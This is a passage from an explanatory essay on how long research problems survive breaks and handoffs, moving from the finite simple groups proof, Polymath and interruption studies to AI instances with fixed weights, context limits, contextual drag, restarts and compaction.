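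Feldon and colleagues suggest that a teacher who helps students with several different investigations has to think through the goals and methods of each. A research assistant often joins a project after someone else has chosen the question and written the grant proposal. People also learn by explaining their reasoning aloud. But the study didn't randomly assign students to teach. The researchers controlled for prior research experience, reasoning scores and the quality of the first proposal, though those who taught might still have differed in other ways. The study also covered only one academic year and measured proposals, so it can't show whether the students later did better research.

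Teaching probably helps someone in the middle of a long project by forcing her to restate what she has come to take for granted. When a student asks why the dominated convergence theorem needs a dominating curve with finite area under it, she has to go back over why her first attempt failed.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

Literature lasts longer than either collaborators or teachers. The hardest test of how much it can preserve is a theorem about finite simple groups.

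A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the six rotations that leave a regular hexagon looking the same form a group. This group can be built from a group of two rotations and a group of three, much as 6 is 2 × 3. Simple groups have no such smaller parts, so they play the role of prime numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

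More than 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages across about 500 articles. They wrote nearly all of it between 1950 and the early 1980s. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell write in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that no individual has read the whole proof. Even specialists skipped parts. The mathematician who reviewed one paper of about 260 pages for a reference journal admitted he hadn't followed all the details.

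The articles preserve the individual arguments well, and a trained reader can still check one of them decades later. They preserve much less of what the group theorists knew about the arguments. The articles contain many small errors that experts expected to be able to fix on the spot, using methods they had learned while working on the problem. A reader without that experience might find an error and not know whether it was harmless. The articles also don't explain how they fit together, because many of them predate any plan for the whole proof.

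In the early 1980s the group theorist Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on partial work that nobody ever published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a monograph of about 1,000 pages.

Publishing a paper did not guarantee that the right people would read it, either. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker report finding many relevant Soviet publications from the period, but hardly any sign that mathematicians on either side of the Iron Curtain cited the other side's classification work. In the West, the group theorists relied heavily on meeting one another. John Thompson lectured on an early stage of one of the most important results at a workshop in Oberwolfach in 1960, long before he published it. Teaching mattered too. Reinhold Baer may not have contributed to the proof himself,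 but he influenced several mathematicians who did.

By the 1980s Gorenstein feared that the proof would be lost in old journals. He, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a second version, which they expected to run to 3,000 or 4,000 pages. It corrects errors, uses later ideas to simplify earlier papers, and shows how the parts connect. Lyons and Solomon carried on after Gorenstein died in 1992, and by 2025 the work was nearly complete. Scientific American describes a much shorter overview, of 350 pages, that they wrote with Aschbacher and Smith. In 2015 Smith was still worried: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The experts had to do this work while they still remembered what the original papers left out.

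### Whether one person must see the whole

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that knowledge of this proof belongs to the community, because each group theorist can check only some of it and must trust colleagues for the rest. Remmert and Waldecker agree that the proof was a team effort but think such a project also needs "at least one person with the whole picture in mind".

In 1972 Gorenstein presented a programme for finishing the classification of finite simple groups. It supposes that the list of known groups is incomplete and considers the smallest simple group missing from it. If mathematicians can show that this group can't exist, the list is complete. Gorenstein divided the possibilities into cases and explained which of them existing papers covered, which were open, and where he expected trouble. People who were there recall that the plan seemed good but completely unrealistic. In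 1976 a leading group theorist wrote to a colleague that he felt "the ball game is over".

The plan let a young mathematician work on one case without understanding the others. It also gave the community a way to tell when the proof was finished. Gorenstein kept track of progress and encouraged people to take on the hard cases, but he did not have all the details in mind. His estimate of the proof's length rose from 5,000–10,000 pages to 10,000–15,000, and he declared the proof complete while the quasithin case was still open.

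The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gorenstein could think about the whole proof the way SF could recall 80 digits, a few labels at a time. Much of the detail behind the labels was in other people's heads or in their papers. Nobody had every detail of the proof in mind, or needed to, as long as someone had the plan in mind. Whether the plan had to belong to one person is less certain. Remmert and Waldecker themselves think a group might have taken over Gorenstein's role, or that the internet might eventually have made coordination possible, perhaps decades later.

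### The Polymath projects

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project to test whether a large group could solve a problem together online. Anyone could join by commenting on a blog, and he asked people to share small or half-formed ideas at once instead of working on them alone.

The first problem was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which here concerns strings of a fixed length made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. In a pattern such as 1∗3∗, replacing both stars with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, if the strings are long enough, any collection containing, say, 1% of them must include all three strings from some pattern. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced tools from another field. Within about two months, the participants found an elementary one.

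Terence Tao later led a project to improve Zhang's result on gaps between primes. With the help of Maynard's method, the participants lowered Zhang's figure from 70 million to 246. The problem suited a group unusually well because people could improve several parts of the proof separately and measure their progress by a single number.

Another project stalled. In 2010 the participants took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns an endless sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every term is +1 or −1. Someone chooses a step d and adds up every d-th term:

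x_d + x_2d + x_3d + … + x_nd

The question was whether, for every such sequence and every limit, some choice of d and n takes this sum further from zero than that limit. The participants reduced this to a question about a more regular kind of sequence, but could not answer it, and activity died down.

Tao solved the problem in 2015, using the project's reduction and new methods that grew out of a breakthrough by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. The group's written record had kept its partial result usable for five years, although Tao had also taken part in the project and did not depend on the record alone. He wrote the final proof himself, after a reader's comment on his blog suggested that the new methods might be relevant.

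## Unbroken thought or short episodes

Nobody works on a problem for years without a break. Even Wiles stopped to sleep and to tell his children stories. The important questions are how short the episodes of work can become before the work suffers, and how much information memory and notes must carry from one episode to the next.

### Half an hour a day

Many academics put off writing until they have a free day. Boice (1989), in *Procrastination, busyness and bingeing*, tested short daily sessions with new faculty members who procrastinated. One group carried on as usual, delaying and then writing in long bursts, and averaged 17 pages of new or revised text in a year. A second group agreed to write for about 30 minutes every day and log their time. A third did the same, but Boice also visited them twice a week without warning to check their logs and urge them on. According to *Write every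 day*, a critique by Helen Sword, the third group wrote more than nine times as many pages as the first and more than twice as many as the second.

The visits therefore more than doubled the output of people who had the same schedule, so session length explains only part of the difference. The first group's average of 17 pages a year suggests that they hardly wrote at all, which means the experiment compares regular writing with very little writing. Boice did not test whether ten half-hour sessions are better than one five-hour session, which would be more useful for a researcher planning her week to know.

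His most widely cited experiment, from 1983, followed 27 academics for ten weeks. Those told to write only if they felt compelled averaged 0.2 pages a day and one creative idea a week. Those who faced a penalty for falling short wrote the most, but they barely met their target of three pages a day and wrote only about half as efficiently as the other groups. According to University Affairs, Sword's objections include that the sample was small and came from one campus.

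Boice (1997), in *Which Is More Productive, Writing in Binge Patterns of Creative Illness*, compared binge writers with similar new professors who wrote briefly every day. The binge writers wrote far less, had fewer papers accepted, listed fewer ideas and scored higher on a test for depression. But both groups had chosen their own habits, so depression may have caused the bingeing.

Boice's work is good evidence that people can sustain a long project in short sessions, and that waiting for a free day is a poor plan. It is weaker evidence about solving problems, because someone can add a page to a half-written article without having the whole article in mind, but someone who has to rebuild a difficult argument before extending it may need most of the half hour to rebuild it.

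### Picking up the thread

Psychologists have measured the time people need to resume a task, though mostly after very short interruptions. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students play a computer game in which they planned tank attacks with limited fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute block, a radar screen replaced the game, and the students classified objects on it for 30 to 45 seconds. When the game came back, they took 3.8 seconds to make their first move, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

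Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, repeated this with 375 students and 13,377 interruptions. The students were slow for about ten responses, or 15 seconds, and lost 4 to 5 seconds in total. Altmann and Trafton's explanation is that a player needs several linked pieces of information, such as goals, plans and earlier results, and that each piece makes the next one easier to retrieve. In their model, the time for response number p after the interruption is

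T = F × e^(−A), where A = a + a² + … + a^(p−1)

F is the time for the first response, and a is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces. A is the total help from pieces already retrieved, which is zero for the first response. The values that fitted the data best were close to F = 4 seconds and a = 0.5. With these round numbers, the model gives:

| Response after the interruption | Help from earlier pieces (A) | Time |
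|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 4.0 seconds |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 2.4 seconds |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 1.9 seconds |
| 4th | 0.875 | 1.7 seconds |
| Much later | close to 1 | 1.5 seconds |

The delays beyond 1.5 seconds add up to about 4.3 seconds, in line with the measured loss. The fitted links grew slightly stronger after the first block of play, from 0.46 to 0.50. Altmann and Trafton connect these links with the retrieval structures of experts, so an expert should find her place faster than a beginner. However, they tested only students who were new to the game.

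Preparing for an interruption can help. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during the Tower of London, a puzzle in which they move coloured balls between pegs to match a pattern. People resumed faster if they'd had a moment to prepare, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed in the meantime. But preparing can take more time than it saves. In Altmann and Trafton's larger experiment, four extra seconds of warning saved only about one second afterwards. In another study with the tank game, 48 students took longer to resume when they had to write notes before the interruption.

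We can't infer from these results how long the mathematician with the spikes needs to resume her work each morning. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, but the longest interruption lasted about a minute. Her night away is about a thousand times as long, and her problem has far more pieces than a tank game. The mechanism may still be similar. She reads her last line, which reminds her of a lemma, and then she remembers why she distrusts it. If so, each reminder depends on something already in her long-term memory, and a stranger who read the same line would get much less from it.

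### Programming in relay

An experiment by the research organisation Ought shows what happens when a problem passes between strangers. Ought wanted to know whether people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts that each make sense on their own, because some proposals for building safe AI systems depend on this. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

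The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write code and leave notes in a shared document. The next player, who had seen none of this work, took over the code and notes for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the right answer, which the website could check. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time was spread unevenly, since 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players. Ought did not test people working alone on the same problems, and concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

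The main difficulty was catching up. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, this player spent the entire ten-minute turn reading. Players began marking which notes the next person could skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document instead of working on the problem. According to a second-hand account, people often repeated earlier work, and some problems were solved only when one player ignored the notes and did everything in a single turn.

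Errors also persisted. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. A person working alone might have made the same mistake, but would have had hours to notice that the results looked wrong.

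The relay worked best when a player left a task that the next person could do without understanding the rest. On one problem about prime numbers, the task in the notes was to write a fast primality test, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. On another problem, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

These players were in a worse position than someone returning to her own work. The mathematician remembers writing her notes, whereas each new player was more like Clive Wearing, who couldn't remember writing his diary. The relay therefore shows how hard it is to continue from notes alone, in very short turns and without practice, but it isn't evidence against one person working in short episodes. The players might also have improved if they had worked together for longer and agreed on how to write notes.

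### When restarting takes all the time

A simple model makes it easier to see why ten minutes was so short. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Suppose each episode has length L and a restart cost of r. The useful share of the episode is then

1 − r/L

A researcher who works for four hours and needs half an hour to find her place has a useful share of 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%. A relay player who reads for eight of ten minutes has a useful share of 1 − 8/10, or 20%. If a problem requires one hour of useful work, the relay needs 30 players and five hours. If each player reads for nine minutes, it needs 60 players and ten hours. If each player reads for all ten minutes, the relay can't solve the problem with any number of players.

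Shortening the restart therefore matters most when episodes are short. If better notes save two minutes, the relay player's useful time doubles from two minutes to four, while the researcher's rises from 210 minutes to 212.

Restarting can also take longer as the work goes on, because there is more to read. Suppose a relay player needs two minutes to read the problem, plus 0.2 minutes for each useful minute earlier players spent.

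| Ten-minute turn | Time spent catching up | Useful time | Total useful time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| 5th | 6.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| 10th | 8.9 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 35.7 minutes |
| 20th | 9.9 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 39.5 minutes |

The total useful work can never exceed 40 minutes, because by then catching up would take the full ten-minute turn (2 + 0.2 × 40). Even a thousand players couldn't solve a problem that requires an hour of useful work. With 30-minute turns, the limit rises to 140 minutes, and three players could finish the same problem.

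A group can get past the limit by condensing its notes, so that each hour of work adds less to read, or by dividing the problem, so that each person reads only one part. Someone who works alone also has the advantage of memory. After a month on a problem, the mathematician doesn't have to reread all her notes every morning, because consolidation has made much of that work part of what she knows. The time she needs to restart can therefore stay near half an hour while the notebook gets thicker.

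The model leaves out several things. A break can help someone abandon a bad approach, and a newcomer may notice an error that the last person kept missing, so some restarts do more good than harm. People also get tired, which limits how much they gain from longer episodes. But some steps need a minimum amount of uninterrupted time. If a step takes three hours of continuous thought, nobody can complete it in two-hour episodes unless they can save their progress partway through.

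### What a record can carry

How well short episodes work depends on the problem. Some problems divide into parts that people can solve separately, as the classification of finite simple groups did under Gorenstein's plan. Restarting after a break then takes little time, however large the project becomes, because each person has to catch up on only one part. Many people can also work at once. But someone has to divide the problem well, or others may spend years on parts that don't fit together.

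Other problems are serial, meaning that each step depends on the last, but easy to record. Extra people can't speed up the work, but the notes can hold everything the next step needs. An extreme example is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet with enough of every nutrient. After each step, one table of numbers describes the whole state of the calculation, so a different person could carry out each step with almost no loss.

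Short episodes are least suited to problems where the necessary understanding is hard to write down. Someone designing an instrument with a laser may find that the best way to fix a fault in the laser is to change the software, or that the customer never needed the feature that caused it. She is likely to see this only if she knows about the laser, the software and the customer at the same time. She could write down many facts about each, but she doesn't know which connection will matter until the fault appears. In research, it is also hard to write down judgements about which directions look promising, such as the mathematician's feeling that the spikes are harmless.

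People disagree about how common such problems are. In an exchange on the website of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines workers who each live for a single day, starting with arithmetic and clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asks how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He chose it because he knows of no everyday metaphor that explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. He argues that the workers might follow the steps of a larger procedure, but none of them would understand what the procedure was doing.

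Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal by Paul Christiano, who wanted to build capable AI systems out of many short pieces of human-like thinking. Christiano agrees that this cannot work better than letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expects even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and hopes to settle this by testing simple tasks on which they expect different results.

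The example of the one-day workers is weaker evidence than it first appears that some understanding can't be written down. Millions of people have learned calculus from textbooks. The workers fail because they live for only one day, and learning calculus takes longer than that. Even perfectly recorded knowledge is useless to someone who has no time to absorb it. Human researchers spend years learning their field, but they do it once and keep most of what they learn.

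Records of real research are better evidence. Tweney had Faraday's own words but learned little from them until he read them in context, and group theorists could repair errors in ways their papers never explained. But Faraday was writing for himself, and the group theorists for colleagues who knew the methods. With more effort, they might have recorded much more of what they knew.

The Polymath project suggests that notes could record much more of a search than they usually do. Scientific American quotes Gowers's remark that it may be the first full account of how mathematicians solved a serious research problem, "complete with false starts, dead ends, etcetera". If he is right, almost nobody had tried to write down an entire search before 2009, so the gaps in most notes are weak evidence of what notes could contain. But the participants had more than the written record, because they had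 followed the discussion as it happened. The article adds that mathematicians at a blackboard communicate through voice and body language, which an online discussion loses, although the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez expects them to adapt.

Another argument against the idea that some understanding can't be written down is that people can always pass on what they can state formally. In this view, intuition only gets them faster to conclusions they could also reach by following rules. The argument is convincing for checking a proof, which a reader can do line by line, but much less so for finding one. If intuition leads a mathematician to try only three of a thousand possible approaches, someone without that intuition may know all the rules and still never finish the search.

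Nobody has counted how many research problems are of this kind, and whether a given problem is one of them probably changes as the work progresses. Understanding seems hardest to write down while a researcher is still deciding what the problem is. Before the mathematician thought to ask how much area the spikes contain, a stranger would have found little in her notes except a theorem that did not apply. Now she can give a colleague one family of curves and ask him for the height and width of the spikes. He could find them in an afternoon without knowing why she wants them.

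## What an AI instance lacks when its weights do not change

The mathematician can find her place within half an hour each morning because the previous day's work has changed her memory. An AI instance's work does not change its weights, so it can draw only on its training, which ended before it started on the problem, and on the text in its context. The table compares the mechanisms that help people with what the instance has.

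| Mechanism in people | Does the instance have it? | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | In another form | A context of up to about a million tokens, stored word for word |
| Chunks | Yes, from training | Patterns from many fields, but none learned on this problem |
| Retrieval structures | In another form | Attention to anything in the context, and searches for anything outside it |
| Consolidation and replay | No | The same weights every morning |
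| Incubation | Partly | No activity during a pause, but a chance to start again without the earlier attempts |
| Restructuring of a problem | Sometimes | A new view that lasts only as long as the text that describes it |
| Restructuring of expertise | No | At best a later model, if someone trains one on the work |
| Notebooks | Yes | Files that it can read much faster than a person can |
| Literature and colleagues | Yes, if it has access | Papers, people and other instances |

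Both mechanisms that the instance lacks entirely would require its weights to change. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) argues that stored text cannot fully make up for their absence. A system that stores everything it learns as separate items must either let the store grow without limit or compress it and risk losing something critical.

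### Two ways for a model to learn

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, p(next token | c, w), where c is the text in the context and w is the weights. In-weight learning changes w. Training does this with the rule from the penguin example, w ← w − η∇L, and the change remains after the training text is gone.

In-context learning changes only c. Given the text "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", a large model will usually continue with "purple", although nobody has told it to name colours. It uses the earlier pairs through attention, which calculates how much each earlier token influences the next one. If someone removes the pairs from the context, the model is exactly as it was before, so some researchers would call this inference rather than learning.

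*The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. When a simple rule separated the categories, as with short and long lines, people learned better from blocked practice, with one category first and then the other. When the category depended on two features at once and there was no simple rule, they learned better from interleaved practice.

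Russin and colleagues gave small neural networks a similar task with 64 items, showing them 32 and testing them on the rest. One network could learn only by changing its weights. They trained another on many related tasks until it could learn a new task from examples in its context. They tested this second network with its weights frozen, then tested it while letting its weights change too.

| Learner | Better practice with a simple rule | Better practice without one |
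|---|---|---|
| People | Blocked | Interleaved |
| Network, weights only | Interleaved | Interleaved |
| Network, context only | Blocked | Did poorly |
| Network, both | Blocked | Interleaved |

The size of the errors explains the last row. When the network can infer the rule from its context, it makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. When it can't, large errors change the weights a lot, and under blocked practice, training on the second category overwrites what the network learned about the first (catastrophic interference).

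Russin and colleagues had prepared the network with blocked practice on tasks that had simple rules, so they had partly built in the advantage of blocking. They found better evidence in two large language models that had no such preparation, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They gave the models the positions of nine coloured animals on a grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other, so anyone who knew where the blue elephant and the red alligator were could work out where to put a blue alligator. In an earlier study, 47 of 58 people managed this after blocked practice and 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. Both models did well, and better with blocked examples, but they did poorly when the grid was rotated so that the simple rule no longer held. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

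In another experiment, they randomly cut off the network's attention to some of the examples in its context. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but those errors changed its weights, so it remembered more when they later tested it without the examples. People also remember something better when they learned it under a heavier load on working memory. An instance with fixed weights gets no such benefit from its errors. The mathematician may learn something from her bad weeks that she never writes down, but the instance's mistakes affect later instances only through the text it leaves.

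### Facts in context and skills in weights

For some purposes, in-context learning works better than changing a model's weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either by fine-tuning the model on it or by putting it in the context. In one test, the information linked fictional celebrities to descriptions, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Some celebrities' names came before the description in some sentences and after it in others, while the rest always had their names first. Each question described a celebrity from this second group and offered four names to choose from.

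The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because it tended to pick names it had seen at the end of training sentences. With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered nearly every question correctly. Learning in context also worked much better than fine-tuning for syllogisms made of nonsense words. For example, the model had to conclude from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

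The advantage was smaller in a richer set of 110 invented categories with properties and relations. There, fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals, probably because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else, putting the material in context barely helped. Lampinen and colleagues also largely closed the gap by having the model draw inferences from the material in context and adding these to the fine-tuning data. The original data already contained the information needed for these inferences, but training on it had not enabled the model to make all of them.

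Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues traced this weakness in small models they trained from scratch (*Latent learning*, 2025). Each model learned many codebooks, lists that pair one set of symbols with another. Some pairs appeared in the lists but never in a coded message. After training, the model could recite a codebook, and it could use these pairs if the codebook was in its context. Without the codebook in context, it almost always failed to use them.

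The problem nearly disappeared when the experimenters retrieved relevant training text and put it back in the context, but they made sure that the right text was always included. An AI instance with a large folder of files has to find the right text itself, just as a researcher has to find the right page in a thick notebook. The models also had to learn to use retrieved text. Without training examples in which one part of a text helped with another, they solved only about 6% of the codebook tests and 12% of a set of reversals.

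For other kinds of material, in-weight learning does better. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on artificial languages whose strings follow a hidden grammar. Fine-tuning and in-context learning used the same examples, up to 1,024 strings, and the test was whether a model then assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to strings with a few errors. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when that language was close to the first. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and in-context learning improved with size, so the gap may be narrower in today's best models.

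These results are compatible if the two methods suit different kinds of knowledge. A fact about a celebrity appears in one sentence and the model has to use it in a new way, while a grammar has to be learned from a thousand examples, none of which states it. Much of what the mathematician needs to carry forward, such as her results and the reasons for her failures, is like the fact about the celebrity, and the context may be the best place for it. Her sense of which spikes are harmless is more like the grammar, because she learned it from many cases. An instance with fixed weights would have to reconstruct it from those cases every time.

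### What happens as the context fills

Putting everything in the context can make a model perform worse. Researchers call this general decline in long contexts "context rot". Even Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of their largest datasets, partly because the material began to interfere with itself as the context grew.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examined how four leading models fail on searches that take many steps. The models often gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer long before their context windows were full. A model with a million-token window may therefore be able to work effectively with only a much smaller amount of text, so waiting until the window fills to intervene may be too late.

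Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, found a different kind of breakdown in a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On four hard tasks, they doubled the limit from 30 model calls to 60. None of the 20 attempts first reached a solution after call 30. Seventeen attempts ended because the model produced three invalid tool responses in a row, 14 of them in the second half. With the limit at 30, only one attempt in 20 had ended this way. A longer run offers more chances to fail, so the length of the context may not be the only cause.

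### Is an instance like a person with amnesia?

A new AI instance resembles a person with anterograde amnesia in some ways. Like Clive Wearing, the conductor who could no longer form new memories, it has expertise acquired long ago but doesn't remember what happened yesterday. It can work well with the information in its context, but once that information is gone, only written notes can restore it.

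Notes are much more useful to the instance than they were to Wearing. He lost an experience within minutes, while an instance keeps its text for as long as the context lasts and can read a long file far faster than any person. It also has an advantage over the psychologist who learned so little from Faraday's diary entries, because the instance that reads the notes has the same weights, and so the same background knowledge, as the one that wrote them. But the later instance lacks the rest of the earlier context, including anything that seemed too obvious to write down.

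Wearing rejected diary entries he did not remember writing. Language models tend to make the opposite error of following text in their context even when there is good reason to doubt it, as the experiments with failed attempts described below show.

In one respect, the instance is worse off than a person with amnesia. Henry Molaison got better at mirror drawing over several days without remembering that he had practised. An instance with fixed weights that does the same kind of calculation every day for a year will be no better at it on the last day than on the first, unless its notes help.

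The analogy also misplaces the damage. Molaison lost the hippocampus, the fast store for new experiences, but his neocortex could still learn slowly. The instance has a working fast store in its context and files, and Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval from such a store to the role of the hippocampus. The instance's slow system, its weights, has stopped learning. The instance can therefore recall yesterday's work in perfect detail, but it will always need the record to do so.

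Rereading notes becomes a problem over a long project. Suppose an instance adds 5,000 tokens of notes a day and reads all of them every morning. After 200 days, the notes alone fill a context window of a million tokens. The mathematician avoids this because she remembers most of what is in her notebook. Reading quickly makes each restart faster, but the instance still has to reread what she would remember.

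### Does a fresh context do the work of incubation?

One theory is that breaks help people because misleading approaches fade from memory. With an AI, someone can remove such an approach completely by starting a new instance without it. Whether this helps depends on how much the old approach was hindering the model.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this by giving models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and telling them to check the solutions before writing their own. Across 11 models and eight kinds of task, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points compared with a clean start. The drop varied greatly between models. On four sets of competition problems, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 27 to 38 points. Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4 points, and GPT-5 lost about 6 on two sets and almost nothing on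 the others. Cheng and colleagues did not test these two stronger models on the other kinds of task, and newer models have since surpassed both.

They also used the Game of 24 to see how the wrong solutions influenced the models. The player combines four numbers to make 24, so that 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. A program can compare the structure of different attempts. The models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts from a clean start did. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. This looks much like fixation in people, who can know that an approach has failed and still return to it.

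A model's own earlier reasoning can also mislead it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems by four open models. In 89% of them, the model committed to a mistaken assumption or an unjustified step and never recovered, although it often went back to check its work. Nearly half of these commitments came in the first fifth of the reasoning.

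Chen and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at different points and let the model continue from there. For GPT-OSS-20B, 17.5% of the new attempts succeeded when the cut came just before the mistake, compared with 6.7% when it came later, while the model was trying to correct itself. Removing the mistake helped, but most attempts still failed. A control system based on this idea raised the average score of an 8-billion-weight model from 64.5% to 69.1%, but the strongest of the four models did no better with it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that a model can sometimes reach the right answer by restarting from the last valid step, and in those cases starting over completely would discard valid steps.

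The experiment closest to incubation used rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. Solving one often requires seeing it in a new way, as the matchstick equations did. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) first tracked the visible reasoning of 11 models on 400 of these puzzles. The models sometimes restructured a problem successfully. But when a model detected a conflict, it made no effective revision afterwards in between a third and two-thirds of attempts, depending on the model.

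Guo and colleagues then took two of the models back to a point where they had noticed a conflict but still had a wrong answer. The models continued either with all their earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a short summary of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the same wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
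| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 |

Removing the old reasoning made the models give up wrong answers much more often, but they mostly replaced them with other wrong answers. It also led to more errors on puzzles they had answered correctly. A fresh context can thus have the effect that the forgetting theory attributes to a break, but that effect was only a small part of what the models needed to solve these puzzles.

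The benefit is harder to find in longer work. Jain and Vedam tried a fresh context on four coding tasks where the agent tended to break down. After three invalid responses, they cleared the conversation but kept the agent's edited files, then gave it the original task and a short summary of the changes. Invalid responses no longer ended the attempts, which suggests that the old conversation had contributed to those responses. But none of the 20 attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. The agent still had its old edits, some of which may have been wrong.

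Starting over completely, with the original files, removes bad edits along with good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a successful attempt takes. If F(c) is the chance that one attempt succeeds within c calls, then q separate attempts of that length succeed with probability

P = 1 − (1 − F(c))^q

Suppose 30 calls are available. On one problem, half of all attempts succeed within ten calls and the rest never do. A single 30-call attempt has a 50% chance of success, while three ten-call attempts have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). On another problem, every attempt succeeds, but only at call 25, so only the long attempt works. An observer who knows only that an attempt hasn't succeeded after ten calls can't tell which problem it is.

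Jain and Vedam used recorded attempts at seven coding tasks to estimate the effect of restarting every 16 calls within a budget of 30. Luna's success rate rose from 83% to 85%, and the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task. The success rate of a DeepSeek model that worked more slowly fell from 69% to 26%, because many of its successes came after call 16. Across all 19 tasks they eventually tried with Luna, restarting made almost no difference. The sample is small and comes from one software project, but the results are a reason to be wary of restarting on a fixed schedule. Wiles worked on his proof for years before the turning point, and a rule that made him start over every two years would have ended the attempt.

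A fresh context also lacks what was established in the old one. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested agents that continued from a compacted context, in which a summary replaces the full text. Among the runs that failed, those whose summary left out something critical repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often. This is only a correlation, but the relay programmers had the same trouble when they took over from strangers.

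People may benefit from a break because they forget selectively. An instance forgets either nothing or everything, so someone has to choose what to pass on to the next one. The experiments on contextual drag suggest that a full record of the mathematician's failed attempt with the dominated convergence theorem could draw the next instance back towards it. Cheng and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by having models rewrite or filter the wrong solutions first. A one-sentence note that every curve above the spikes has infinite area might do less harm than three pages of the failed proof, though their experiments did not test such a note.

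## Carrying work past the context window

An instance that works on the mathematician's spikes for long enough will fill even a million-token window, and its work may get worse well before then. Some of the text then has to be removed, and the later work depends on what remains. Most methods for carrying work forward keep it as text, in the context or in files. A few research groups are also testing models that store what they read in their weights.

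### Compaction

In compaction, the instance works until its context reaches a threshold, often 70 to 90% of the window (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026, *Beyond Compaction*). The software that runs the instance then pauses the work and has a model summarise everything so far. The instance resumes with the summary in place of the full text. When the context fills again, the model writes a new summary from the first one and the work done since.

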